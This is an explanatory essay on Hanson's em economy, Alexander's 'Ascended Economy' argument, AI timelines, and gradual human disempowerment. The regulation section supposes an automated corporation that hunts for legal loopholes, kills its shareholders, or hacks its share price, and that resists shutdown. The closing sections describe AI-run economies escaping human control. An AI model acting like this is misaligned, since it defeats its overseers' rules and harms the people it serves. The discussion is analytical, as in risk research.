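# Scott Alexander's Review of The Age of Em and the Ascended Economy

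## Hanson's emulation economy and the exchange it started

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts what would happen to work, wages and social life if engineers could cheaply copy human brains into software. He expects these copies, called ems (short for emulations), to do nearly all the work in an economy that grows far faster than today's. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reviewed the book that spring. He admired and recommended it, but he suspected that workers in such an economy would keep losing human traits until little that was human remained. In a second essay, he took this idea further and described an economy that keeps expanding although it no longer serves any human purpose.

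Hanson was then an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016) also lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. The book covers a similarly wide range of subjects, from the cooling pipes of em cities to courtship between copies. Hanson assumes one new technology and applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to it. By default, he also assumes competitive markets and light regulation.

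Alexander posted his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex on 28 May 2016, four days before the hardback came out on 1 June. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* on his own blog, Overcoming Bias. Many of Alexander's readers doubted the bleakest part of the review, so he then expanded that part in *Ascended Economy?*, also on Slate Star Codex. Hanson's post quotes and answers only the review, so it doesn't show what he thought of the longer argument.

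### What an em is

In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson defines an em as a computer model of a particular human brain. To make one, someone scans the brain, records the features and connections of its cells, and builds a model that processes signals according to them. If the model is good enough, it responds to the world much as the original brain would, and one could talk with it and persuade it to do a job. It has the memories, skills and temperament of the person who was scanned.

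Hanson guesses that brain emulation will become possible within roughly a century, before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. Alexander disputes that emulation will come first.

Alexander's Slate Star Codex review identifies three differences between an em and a biological person. The first is that an em has no natural body. Most ems would live and work in virtual reality, where a penthouse costs almost nothing to create and nobody feels hunger or falls ill. A minority would operate robot bodies. Somebody would still have to pay for every em's computer hardware, energy and cooling, and for the land the hardware occupies.

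An em's speed is also adjustable. Hanson estimates that ems could run anywhere from a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster, with cost rising in proportion to speed. His typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so it experiences about a thousand years in one calendar year.

The third difference is that ems can be copied, and nearly everything strange about the em economy follows from it. A copy remembers the same past as the original up to the moment of copying, and the two diverge from there. The owner of the hardware can also pause, store or delete an em.

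### Why pay falls to the cost of hardware

Suppose the hardware to run one em at human speed rents for $100 a year, a figure Alexander uses in an example about retirement, and the best programmer among the ems does work worth $50,000 a year to her employer and is willing to be copied. If she is paid $50,000, a second copy could offer the same skill for $40,000 and a third for $20,000, and both would still earn far more than their rent. As long as pay is well above $100, someone can profit by adding another copy. A copy paid less than $100 cannot cover its rent, so pay settles near $100 however gifted the programmer is.

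Among biological people the same competition runs into a shortage, because a skilled worker takes decades to raise and each one needs separate training. An em needs training once. Hanson put the result as a sum when he talked to io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* before the book came out. In symbols:

wage = *h* + *T*/*N* + *p*

Here *h* is the cost of the hardware, *T* the cost of training an em for the job, *N* the number of copies that share the training, and *p* the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work. If training costs $100,000 and 10,000 copies share it, training adds $10 to the cost of each copy.

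The last term makes the result approximate. On the website for *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers can choose among scans of a thousand people and a thousand useful mind tweaks (small edits to the brain model). In the example, wages would fall to somewhere between $100 and $400.

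Economists call this a Malthusian outcome, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic of Hanson's, considers the model a colossal failure for biological humans over the last few centuries but thinks it works well once minds can be copied like software. According to the passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, the derivation also needs two conditions: enough ems must be willing to copy themselves into new jobs, and they must not band together to avoid competing. The first is easier to meet than it looks, since a single willing worker can fill any number of jobs, but the second is a real restriction. A government could also impose a minimum wage. Hanson grants that this would raise pay, but he expects evasion through hidden copies and a loss of business to places with laxer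 rules.

The same passage implies a different mix of jobs. Employers today hire fewer lawyers than they might because lawyers cost more than janitors. When brilliant ems are as plentiful as mediocre ones, the premium for talent mostly disappears, so firms hire more lawyers.

For an em, a subsistence wage is one that just pays the rent on its hardware. It still buys a comfortable virtual home, but Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, which leaves them very little time to enjoy it.

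### The rested worker and the thousand best people

Sleep is expensive in such an economy because a sleeping em occupies hardware. If an em works eight hours and rests for sixteen, its employer pays for three hours of hardware for each hour worked. Hanson's solution is a short-lived copy, which he calls a spur. The employer saves the em's state once, when it is well rested. Each morning it starts a new copy from that state, runs it for eight hours, and deletes it at night. Each hour of work then takes only one hour of hardware, a saving of two thirds. Hanson thinks this saving is large enough that most ems would be spurs at any given moment.

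Spurs suit only some kinds of work. Alexander's example is a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember any of them the next morning. When workers improve by remembering earlier work, deleting the spur loses that learning, which Hanson counts as a drawback of using spurs.

Alexander extends the idea to holidays. One long-lived em spends every day on vacation, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure, though 99.9% of the company's ems are at work.

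Hanson expects ems to have their own view of whether deletion amounts to killing. A spur near the end of its shift would ask whether the afternoon is worth remembering, and might shrug off the loss as a person shrugs off a forgotten party. Some spurs would instead retire and run very slowly, which is very cheap. Alexander adds that the economy does not need everyone to share this attitude toward deletion, because the people who hold it are the ones who will volunteer for copying.

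Selection also determines who the ems are. A firm that can copy its best candidate without limit has no reason to hire the second best, so a small edge in productivity is enough to win a whole occupation. In his book, Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from the thousand humans best suited to em jobs, though he told Klein "the best few hundred". These would be people of the calibre of Olympic medallists or heads of state, and mostly workaholics. All the copies of one person form a clan, which invests and negotiates for its members and is legally responsible for them. Alexander imagines a bar where the bartender and all the customers are Elon Musk.

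### Growth, and the people who live off it

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson's baseline for the em economy is a doubling every month or so, and in a passage Alexander quotes, he allows for doublings every "year, month, week, or day". Growth would be faster mainly because ems run on computers, so factories could produce workers as well as machines. Today a manufacturer can add machines quickly but has to wait for people.

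Alexander's summary attributes the em economy's growth partly to ems that think a thousand times faster than people. Hanson lists that idea among the myths about growth. The cost of running an em rises with its speed, so the hardware for one em at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand ems at human speed, and the economy would get about the same amount of thinking for the same money.

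Hanson reaches his monthly doubling time in two ways. First, he estimates that a present-day machine shop or factory needs one to three months to produce machines similar to its own and equal in total mass. Second, he extrapolates from past growth. He estimates that the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000, and the industrial economy every 15. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the shift to industry by about 67. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

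Neither argument is strong by itself. The historical one extrapolates from two ratios, and Hanson himself calls its results "clearly fantastic predictions" that rest on a few poorly understood data points. The factory can reproduce its own machines only as fast as its slowest supplier allows, whether that is a mine, a power station or a chip plant. Caplan, again on Econlib (2016), objected that a claim of monthly doubling needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson "definitely does not possess". He seems right about the number, but his objection doesn't refute the weaker claim that an economy able to manufacture its workers would grow much faster than one that has to raise them. Most of the scenario depends on this weaker claim.

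Hanson allows the em era only one or two calendar years. Past eras each lasted roughly seven to ten economic doublings before a faster one replaced them, and an em economy that doubled every month would double ten times in less than a year. Ems running at the typical speed would experience the era as a millennium or two. Hanson does not claim to know what would follow.

Biological humans spend these years in retirement. They can no longer earn a living, since ems outperform them at almost everything, but many own shares, land or patents that grow in value with the em economy. Hanson expects humans' share of total wealth to fall even as their own wealth rises fast. If human savings doubled every two months, half as often as the economy, $10,000 would still become $640,000 within a year. Alexander describes the result as a doddering aristocracy that spends enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands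 of ems in luxury.

This comfort depends on humans owning assets and on ems respecting property law, neither of which the growth rate guarantees. Hanson told io9 that people with nothing but their labour to sell "may or may not get charity from other humans", and he advised Klein to make sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance. Ems could take what humans own, but Hanson hopes they will refrain because the same property rules keep the peace among ems, and because retired ems, who like humans are slow and live on savings, will want those rules upheld.

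### How much Hanson claims, and where the two men differ

Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming that they do. He puts the chance that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Alexander acknowledges that these figures are modest but finds it hard to reconcile that modesty with the book's level of detail, which includes two pages on how people of the far future might swear.

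In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes the disagreement as narrow. He writes that his book is about what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change, and that on this subject Alexander "accepts pretty much all its claims". They disagree about how likely ems are to come first and how valuable the civilisation they build would be, two side questions on which Hanson says he has less expertise.

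The summary is slightly oversimplified. Alexander also predicts that employers would edit and drug ems until they were "effectively inhuman". This is a forecast about what happens after cheap ems arrive, so it falls within the book's main subject. Hanson treats the point as one about values, but later in the same post he also disputes it as a forecast, arguing that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive.

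Alexander calls the end point of that process the Ascended Economy, an economy whose activity has drifted so far from human control that it no longer serves human purposes. He took the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, though he was not entirely sure he was reading it correctly, and he regards Hanson's em economy as an early stage toward it.

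## Whether human-like minds would keep their place in the economy

An em has an ordinary human mind, so it gets tired, falls in love and worries about what its colleagues think. Alexander doubts that such minds would last long in a competitive economy. He thinks engineers might build non-emulation AI, which copies no brain, before anyone can make an em, in which case ems would never get the jobs Hanson predicts for them. Or, if ems came first, employers might edit them until little of the human mind remained.

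In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander compares Hanson's forecast to *Star Wars*, where starfighters can cross the galaxy but still need human pilots. A battle between drones would have made a dull film, but by 2016 real air forces were already moving away from pilots. Alexander suspects that Hanson also gives human-like beings the central role because they are easier to write about. That might explain an error in the forecast, but whether there is one depends on how fast brain emulation and AI advance.

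### Hanson's estimate of when AI would arrive

Hanson's case for ems coming first relies on an informal survey he began in 2012, at a conference for AI researchers who work with probability. He asked people with twenty years' experience how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson wrote that his own answer was 5 to 10% of the distance, and that the colleagues he asked roughly agreed.

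At 10% every twenty years, covering the whole distance to human-level ability takes 200 years, and at 5% it takes 400. Twenty of those years have already passed, so 180 to 380 remain. Alexander reports the result as "at least 400 years", which treats the upper estimate as a minimum. In the book, Hanson estimates that half of AI's subfields will reach human level in two to four centuries. A broadly capable AI would probably take longer, he adds, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields. Alexander's figure is therefore higher than the calculation supports, though Hanson leaves the upper end open.

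The sample was small, about fifteen people according to *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, a comparison by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Their answers varied widely. A researcher in natural language processing said 20%, and one working on human-understandable explanations said less than 0.5%. A specialist in constraint satisfaction (problems such as timetabling) said computers had passed humans twenty years earlier.

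The later answers also undermine the assumption of steady progress. When AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) first summarised the results, only one respondent had noticed any acceleration. Of the five people Hanson added in 2015 and 2016, three said that their field had sped up in the last few years. A larger survey in 2016 asked similar questions. Extrapolating its answers in the same way, AI Impacts got 36 years for all respondents and 142 for those with at least twenty years in their subfield, compared with 372 for Hanson's group.

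Alexander objected that even if past progress had been slow, a richer economy with better tools would speed it up. The book's answer, citing a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues, is that extra research funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress. Alexander found that the study related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research, and he added that private research money usually has a much larger effect. The study is weak evidence about software, though it may well be right about crops.

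Growth in computing power makes the straight-line estimate even harder to defend. The computation available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold over the two decades Hanson asked about. If every further twenty years' worth of progress needed another thousandfold increase, three centuries of it would multiply the starting amount by about 10<sup>45</sup>. That would be far more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains. It is more plausible that the researchers' percentages understated how fast the remaining progress would come.

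Alexander also complained that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, in favour of "meeting experienced AI experts informally". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained that researchers contradict themselves when the question is reworded. In one survey, they expected computers to be able to do almost everything in roughly half the time they expected it to take for most people to lose their jobs. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't show that the true date is centuries away. Hanson also didn't hold brain emulation to the same standard. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson asked no neuroscientist when it would be ready, and relied on a few hopeful futurists for his guess of about a century.

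Alexander's last objection comes from the history of technology. Engineers built cars without imitating muscle, aeroplanes without flapping wings, and coal power stations without imitating the chemistry of a cell. He expects AI to follow the same pattern.

Hanson thinks copying a mind can be easier than designing one. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares an em to an old program running on a new computer. An emulator makes the new machine behave like the old one, so nobody has to understand the program. To do the same for a brain, engineers would need cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a working model of every kind of brain cell. The comparison is weakest on the third requirement, because programmers writing an emulator can look up how the old computer works, while neuroscientists have no such documentation for neurons. Alexander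 notes that neuroscientists were still unsure how much small molecules and glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons) matter.

### Where the two technologies stand

The worm *C. elegans* shows how much work remains after scanning. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986. Thirty years later, the OpenWorm project, which Alexander quotes, was still "reluctant to make bold claims" about how closely its simulation resembled the living animal.

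Brain mapping has advanced a great deal since Alexander's review. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation built on that map correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. These projects mostly address Hanson's requirement for better scans. The fly simulation treats neurons as nearly identical simple units, so it does little to meet his requirement for a model of each cell type. It also doesn't reproduce what one particular fly has learned.

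AI that isn't based on brain emulation already does skilled work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, describes AI systems completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 they would succeed about half the time on reasonably difficult projects of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. He also raised his probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from a forecasting group, moved the group's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks about a year and a half earlier.

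On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage. His naive median estimate is that AI will take ten years to spread through the economy once it is capable enough, but he says it could happen faster because AI can do much of the work of installing itself.

Hanson's forecasts for human-level AI have changed less than the technology has. In 2019 he still thought it was at least a century away, perhaps several. When the language model GPT-3 was making news, he wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that his median estimate was about 2150 and that he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He has changed his view more on which technology will come first. In the book, he assumes that ems arrive well before other human-level AI, but he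 later called emulation only "a bit more likely" to come first than AI based on large language models.

Even that now looks too optimistic about ems. AI systems are doing long professional projects for paying customers, while brain emulation has only reached the fruit fly. Hanson proposed watching how much the economy pays for AI compared with human workers, a share he described as very low and rising very slowly. Fast-growing AI revenue is the kind of evidence that should change his mind, although a small share can grow quickly for years and still be small.

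None of this refutes Hanson's account of what would happen if cheap ems came first, but even then, non-emulation AI might follow quickly. Hanson has measured the remaining AI research in doublings of the economy, and three centuries at today's pace is about twenty doublings. If ems appeared halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months.

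### From suppressed desire to a reward switch

If ems do come first, their makers could alter minds without understanding the brain well enough to design a mind from scratch. Alexander compares this to changing a web page's background colour by trial and error, without knowing the language the page is written in. Many tweaks would imitate psychiatric drugs but have fewer drawbacks, because an edit can act on one small region alone, while a drug spreads through the whole brain and body.

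Research on ems would also be much easier than research on people. An experimenter could run a trial on thousands of copies of the same mind and use a saved version to restore any copy that died. Alexander thinks this would remove the practical and ethical obstacles that slow brain science today. But the ethical obstacles would disappear only if ems agreed to such experiments or the law ignored their objections.

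Alexander's first example, taken from Hanson's book, is sex. Ems reproduce by copying, so sexual desire uses time and attention without producing workers. Hanson says that ems may suppress it, perhaps with a switch they control, and that many of the most productive might accept this. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds "may" far too cautious. He notes that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire, and he expects an em version "about ten minutes after" the era begins.

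Alexander next considers stimulants such as Adderall and modafinil. Their main drawbacks for people are addiction and damage to health, but an em has no body, and its owner can restore an earlier copy if the mind goes wrong. Alexander therefore sees no reason why an employer wouldn't dose every worker all the time, in only the brain regions where the drug helps. He refers to a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy. In Alexander's version, someone raises the em's dose instead of deleting him, so that his mind can no longer drift.

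The last step is wireheading, which means stimulating a mind's reward system directly, so that pleasure no longer depends on what the mind does. This takes brain surgery in people, but would take only a line of code in an em. In one version Alexander considers, ems control the stimulation themselves and can feel as good as they like whenever they like, so the question of leisure no longer matters. In the other, the employer controls it and decides what the worker enjoys.

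Employers would stop copying an em that gave itself unlimited pleasure, because it would have little reason to work and could not pay its rent. They would keep employing an em that felt pleasure only when it worked. Alexander doesn't spell this out, but it strengthens his argument, since a market is more likely to select this second version, the one he fears most.

Hanson expects little slavery among ems. He thinks they will have strong rule of law, that free workers produce more than slaves, and that an owner gains little from enslaving someone who already works for subsistence pay. Alexander replies that slavery "isn't nearly as abject" as having someone else control one's reward centre. Unlike a slave, who can hate the work and want to escape, a worker whose employer sets the reward may want nothing except the task, and so has no reason to resist or seek legal help. Hanson's three reasons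 don't rule out this kind of control, because the worker may have signed a contract, she is highly motivated, and the employer gains her full attention as well as her cheap labour.

Consent would not be much of a barrier either, because employers could copy the few minds that accept a reward switch, just as they copy the few that accept deletion.

Alexander describes a spectrum from present-day humans to the Ascended Economy. Ems, who have already given up their bodies and the ordinary way of having children, fall between the two. Some ems still get leisure time, those further along get none, and employers have edited the last ones to want no leisure and think only about work. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between an economy of these last ems and one with no human-like minds, because the same thoughts would lead to the same results. This can happen without any single edit looking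 monstrous, as long as each makes the worker slightly cheaper or more productive and nobody has the power to stop the next one.

### Whether human traits would pay for themselves

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander has "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors". Evolution kept our mental habits because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects em employers to repair and reuse them rather than start again. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, and that letting the mind wander takes time from the current task but helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help to form relationships. Hanson offers as an example Alexander himself, who has a demanding job, writes long essays in his spare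 time, and would probably not achieve much more on drugs that narrowed his attention.

Hanson's case for breaks in his book is that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute, while rest restores about 1% a minute. At those rates, a worker loses 6% in an hour and needs six minutes to recover, so breaks take up about a tenth of the day. But in 2022, Patricia Albulescu and colleagues pooled experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes and found that they left people somewhat more energetic and less tired, while the average gain in performance was small and not statistically reliable. The gain was weakest for demanding mental work, which seems to need longer rests.

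Even if ems benefited greatly from rest, they might not get it, because an employer could replace a tired worker with a fresh spur. Hanson draws this conclusion in the book, where he expects many tasks to take about an hour and many spurs to last about as long. Breaks would survive mainly in jobs that require remembering what happened an hour ago, such as managing a long project, and most ems at any moment would be doing other work.

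The evidence on stimulants favours Hanson more. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found a small benefit from methylphenidate (Ritalin), a smaller one from modafinil, and none from the amphetamine in their analysis. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave forty healthy volunteers each of these drugs and a placebo on separate occasions, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag of limited capacity. The volunteers tried harder on the drugs, spending longer and making more moves, but they chose their moves less well. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug.

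That last result matters for an economy that copies only its best workers, because they have the most to lose from a crude stimulant. It also supports Hanson's guess about Alexander's own productivity. But the volunteers took ordinary pills that acted on their whole brains, while Alexander imagines an edit confined to a few regions, tested on thousands of copies and switched off whenever it does harm. The trials show that today's drugs would make poor mind tweaks, but they are much weaker evidence about the best tweak an em laboratory could find.

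Daydreaming is more likely to survive than rest, because a fresh copy can replace a tired em but cannot supply a useful new idea. Employers might still allow it only in certain jobs, letting an em who looks for new products daydream while keeping an em who checks invoices focused.

Office politics is harder to defend on Hanson's grounds. A worker who is good at it wins promotions over one who isn't, but the firm may gain nothing. If employers choose which edits to buy, they will keep the ability to cooperate and may try to remove the politicking. If clans of copies choose for their members, they have more reason to keep both.

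A commenter under Hanson's post argued that only the best edit matters, even if most edits do damage. An edited em that did the same work with 10% less processing power would cost $90 to run, instead of the $100 rent in the earlier example. Its developers could charge 5% of its wage as a licence fee, and it would still be cheaper than its unedited rivals. Employers would copy it across the industry, and the developers would collect 5% of that industry's wages until someone made a better one. That income would pay for much more research into editing.

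This is a strong reply to Hanson's general point that human minds are hard to improve. A thousand failed edits matter little if one success can be copied without limit. It also explains why the pressure would continue, since each improved em becomes the standard that the next has to beat. But it doesn't show what the winning edits would remove. Cutting processing by 10% might mean deleting the parts of the brain that once controlled digestion, which hardly anyone would miss. Alexander also has to show that love, curiosity and a life outside work are waste to an employer. He is probably right about narrow, repetitive jobs, but his case is weaker for a scientist or a negotiator.

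Hanson defends the usefulness of human traits only for the early em era, and offers no "long term assurances" beyond it. But even if that era lasted only a year or two, researchers running at the typical em speed would have a thousand subjective years or more to work on the next edit.

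## How an economy could stop serving people

A company staffed by heavily edited ems would still have customers and owners, and in Hanson's scenario many of the owners are retired humans. It would still make things that somebody wanted, however strange its workers became. Alexander makes the bleaker claim that the human customers and owners could disappear too, while output kept growing.

### The battery company

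Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, everyone has a personal reason for taking part. The inventor believes technology can improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The car's buyer is a suburban mother who wants to drive her child to soccer practice.

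The company then replaces these people one group at a time. A genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best, replaces the inventor. Robots replace the workers, and an algorithm that runs businesses replaces the chief executive. An investment fund run by another algorithm then buys the company, which now sells its batteries to other companies for trucks that carry raw materials. If the same thing happens everywhere, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run firms that sell only to one another. Alexander calls such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", even though it could still open mines, build factories and perhaps settle other planets.

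The first three replacements follow from the pursuit of profit, since shareholders gain when a machine does a job more cheaply. The last two need another explanation, because shareholders don't get richer by being replaced, and a company has no reason to turn away a mother who wants to buy a car.

The passage first appeared in the Slate Star Codex review, and Alexander reprinted it in the follow-up essay, "slightly edited for clarity". One edit changes the claim by removing a line from the last stage: "There are no humans left; it isn't economically efficient to continue having humans". Later in the follow-up, Alexander imagines people who are alive and extremely rich. This version is easier to defend, because a company that can dismiss its workers has no comparable way to get rid of humanity.

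Nick Land, from whom Alexander took the idea, describes capitalism as a process that escapes human control. On Alexander's reading, Hanson concentrates on the participants in the future economy, while Land thinks the economy acquires a kind of agency and directs civilisation towards growth. Land welcomes this result, which horrifies Alexander. Alexander has doubts about his reading of Land, so he describes the follow-up only as "inspired by" Land, and the quotation marks are his own.

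### Steel for robots and robots for steel

Scott Alexander describes two companies to show how firms could carry on without a final customer. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts payment in money or in the other's product, so they could keep trading and growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

As an invented example, suppose that building a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel, and that the robot mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then produce 1,200 tonnes, enough to build 120 replacements. After ten generations there are about 620 robots. If each robot produced only 9 tonnes, their number would shrink to zero. The loop can therefore grow without human customers, as long as each robot produces more steel than it took to build.

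Now suppose that human owners take 200 of the first 1,200 tonnes to build bridges. The remaining 1,000 tonnes go into replacing the hundred worn-out robots, and the owners can take another 200 tonnes every generation until the ore runs out. The robots and mines are the same in both cases, so whether they serve anyone depends on who owns the surplus and what the owners do with it.

A real loop would also need power, computer chips and spare parts. Alexander admits that he can't tell whether a whole economy could form such a loop, though he adds that "you only need one". His real example of an accidental loop is two pricing algorithms that drove a book on fly genetics above $20 million. But the algorithms only reacted to each other's prices, and neither earned anything from the other that could have paid for another round.

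AI agents have since traded in experiments. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put groups of six agents, built on GPT or DeepSeek language models, into simulated worlds without telling them how to trade. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus a small amount for every call to its model, and dropped out when its energy ran out. In a world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages but never gave each other energy. In twelve worlds that offered three paid cybersecurity tasks a day, they made 86 transfers, including loans. Many of these transfers kept the recipient going for another day. The agents made only one transfer in four further worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where it did.

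These agents traded when it helped them keep working, but they didn't form a closed loop. New energy appeared only when an agent solved a task the experimenters had set, so the experimenters were in effect the customers. The agents also ran at a loss, earning 944 units across the twelve worlds while their daily charges and model calls came to roughly 3,800 at the experiment's prices. The equivalent in the steel example would be a robot that takes 10 tonnes to build and mines about 2.5. Because the experimenters chose the prices, the loss doesn't predict how real AI companies would fare.

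### The shareholders of last resort

Alexander gives his own reasons to doubt that companies would stop serving people. The first companies must sell to humans because there is nobody else to sell to yet. Later companies sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of sales should end with a person. A rich person could pay to set up a loop that served nobody, but would have no reason to. He applies the same reasoning to ownership. One fund may own another, but a human must have put up the first money, so humans should always be "the stockholders of last resort", though he adds, "is this right?"

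A commenter, Graeme, made a related objection to the version in the review. Graeme argued that even if AI made almost everyone obsolete within a few years, a few million people would own the first AI systems, and they would be exceptionally rich and still want things. Graeme also thought the economy could change only as fast as humans put AI in charge, which would give people time to choose something else.

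This is a good answer to the scenario in which human customers vanish. But rich consumers might still direct only a small part of the economy. Alexander expects output to grow far faster than population. He doubts that a few billion people could find sensible uses for a galaxy's output, and imagines companies fetching them glacier water from Pluto.

Humans could also give their ownership away. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematical research. He thinks this would do little harm, because the charity might hold only 0.1% of the economy's money and have only that much influence. But its share could grow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the charity and the human owners both earn 10% a year, but the charity reinvests everything while the humans spend enough that their wealth grows by only 8%. After about 375 years, the charity would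 be as rich as all the humans together. A charity that spent its income on mathematicians would grow more slowly, but one designed to fund as much mathematics as possible in the long run might save for centuries.

Alexander also worries about small errors that build up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mining firm from any human customer, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mining firm could end up doing something no person wants. He mentions a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so traders could profit from tiny signal delays between the two markets, and he isn't sure whose needs that would serve.

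If each layer preserves 99% of the purpose of the layer below, about 37% of the original purpose survives after a hundred layers. At 95%, less than 1% survives. This calculation assumes that purpose can be treated as a quantity and that nobody corrects the errors. In practice, a battery maker sends back bad steel, even if many layers separate the battery maker from the final driver. Buyers correct the faults they notice and care about. Errors are most likely to accumulate when they cost the buyer nothing, as with pollution, or when the buyer can't detect them.

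Automation could make more errors undetectable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking becomes the bottleneck as machines do more of the work, and that a firm can then gain by using output nobody has verified. It calls the result a Hollow Economy, but also identifies forces that could prevent it.

### When regulation becomes an alignment problem

Alexander thinks an automated economy with human shareholders could be a "really good outcome" for a while, especially if governments or charities gave every citizen some shares. But he expects regulation to fail in the long run. Companies exist to make money, while the public wants them to make money without wrecking the environment or using slave labour. Laws help, but companies look for loopholes or gain influence over their regulators.

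An ascended corporation, whose workers, managers and investors are all software or machines, would make this harder. It would have no employees to refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and only the ethical qualms that someone had programmed into it. Programming those qualms correctly is the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people want.

Suppose Brazil bans companies from paving over the Amazon, and programmers tell an ascended corporation to maximise shareholder value while obeying local law. The corporation has a reason to search for loopholes, and Alexander expects it to find one if it is much more intelligent than the law's authors. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also doubted that an AI could be controlled by giving it a goal and forbidding some ways of reaching it. In an extreme case, the corporation might kill its shareholders, because its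 goal is to raise the value of the shares whether or not their owners are alive. Or it might hack the stock market to raise its share price, which would be a corporate form of wireheading.

He also doubts that governments could shut such companies down. His example is an automated version of Uber that takes payment in cryptocurrency and rewards anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest its programmer, but he thinks they could destroy the company only by arresting every driver and passenger. This claim is too strong, since heavy fines for a few drivers would scare off many others.

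The history of the DAO also counts against Alexander's argument. He cites this fund, which had no managers and was run by software on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, as an early step towards automated companies. A few weeks after his essay, an attacker used a flaw in its code to take about $50 million. The following month, most of the network adopted a software change that returned the money. People could overrule the code because they still ran the computers, which they might not do in an economy run by AI.

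Alexander writes, however, "I don't think the future will be like this." He expects superintelligence to transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone has time to build an economy around it. He would expect the Ascended Economy if Hanson were right about slow AI progress and fast economic growth but wrong about human-like workers.

His more recent forecasts have events happening in a similar order. *My AI Opinions* starts from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median guess is that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will follow within four years, well before the earlier AI has finished spreading through the economy.

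### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of control that needs no sudden jump in AI ability and no AI that seeks power. It cites "Ascended Economy?" when suggesting that some AI systems might effectively own themselves and when discussing automated companies that form self-sufficient parts of the economy. Its main claim is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People can control institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but an institution that depends on human work has to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative even when nobody is trying to steer it.

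The paper begins by noting that workers receive about 60% of US GDP and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can buy things because they can work, so if AI replaces their labour, they also lose much of their influence over what companies produce. Alexander misses this connection in his review. He says most consumers are already companies, governments and other organisations, but firms buy steel and trucks largely to make things households eventually pay for.

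Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. The second outcome provides a mechanism for the line Alexander cut from his review, because rising prices could get rid of people without any company deciding to do so.

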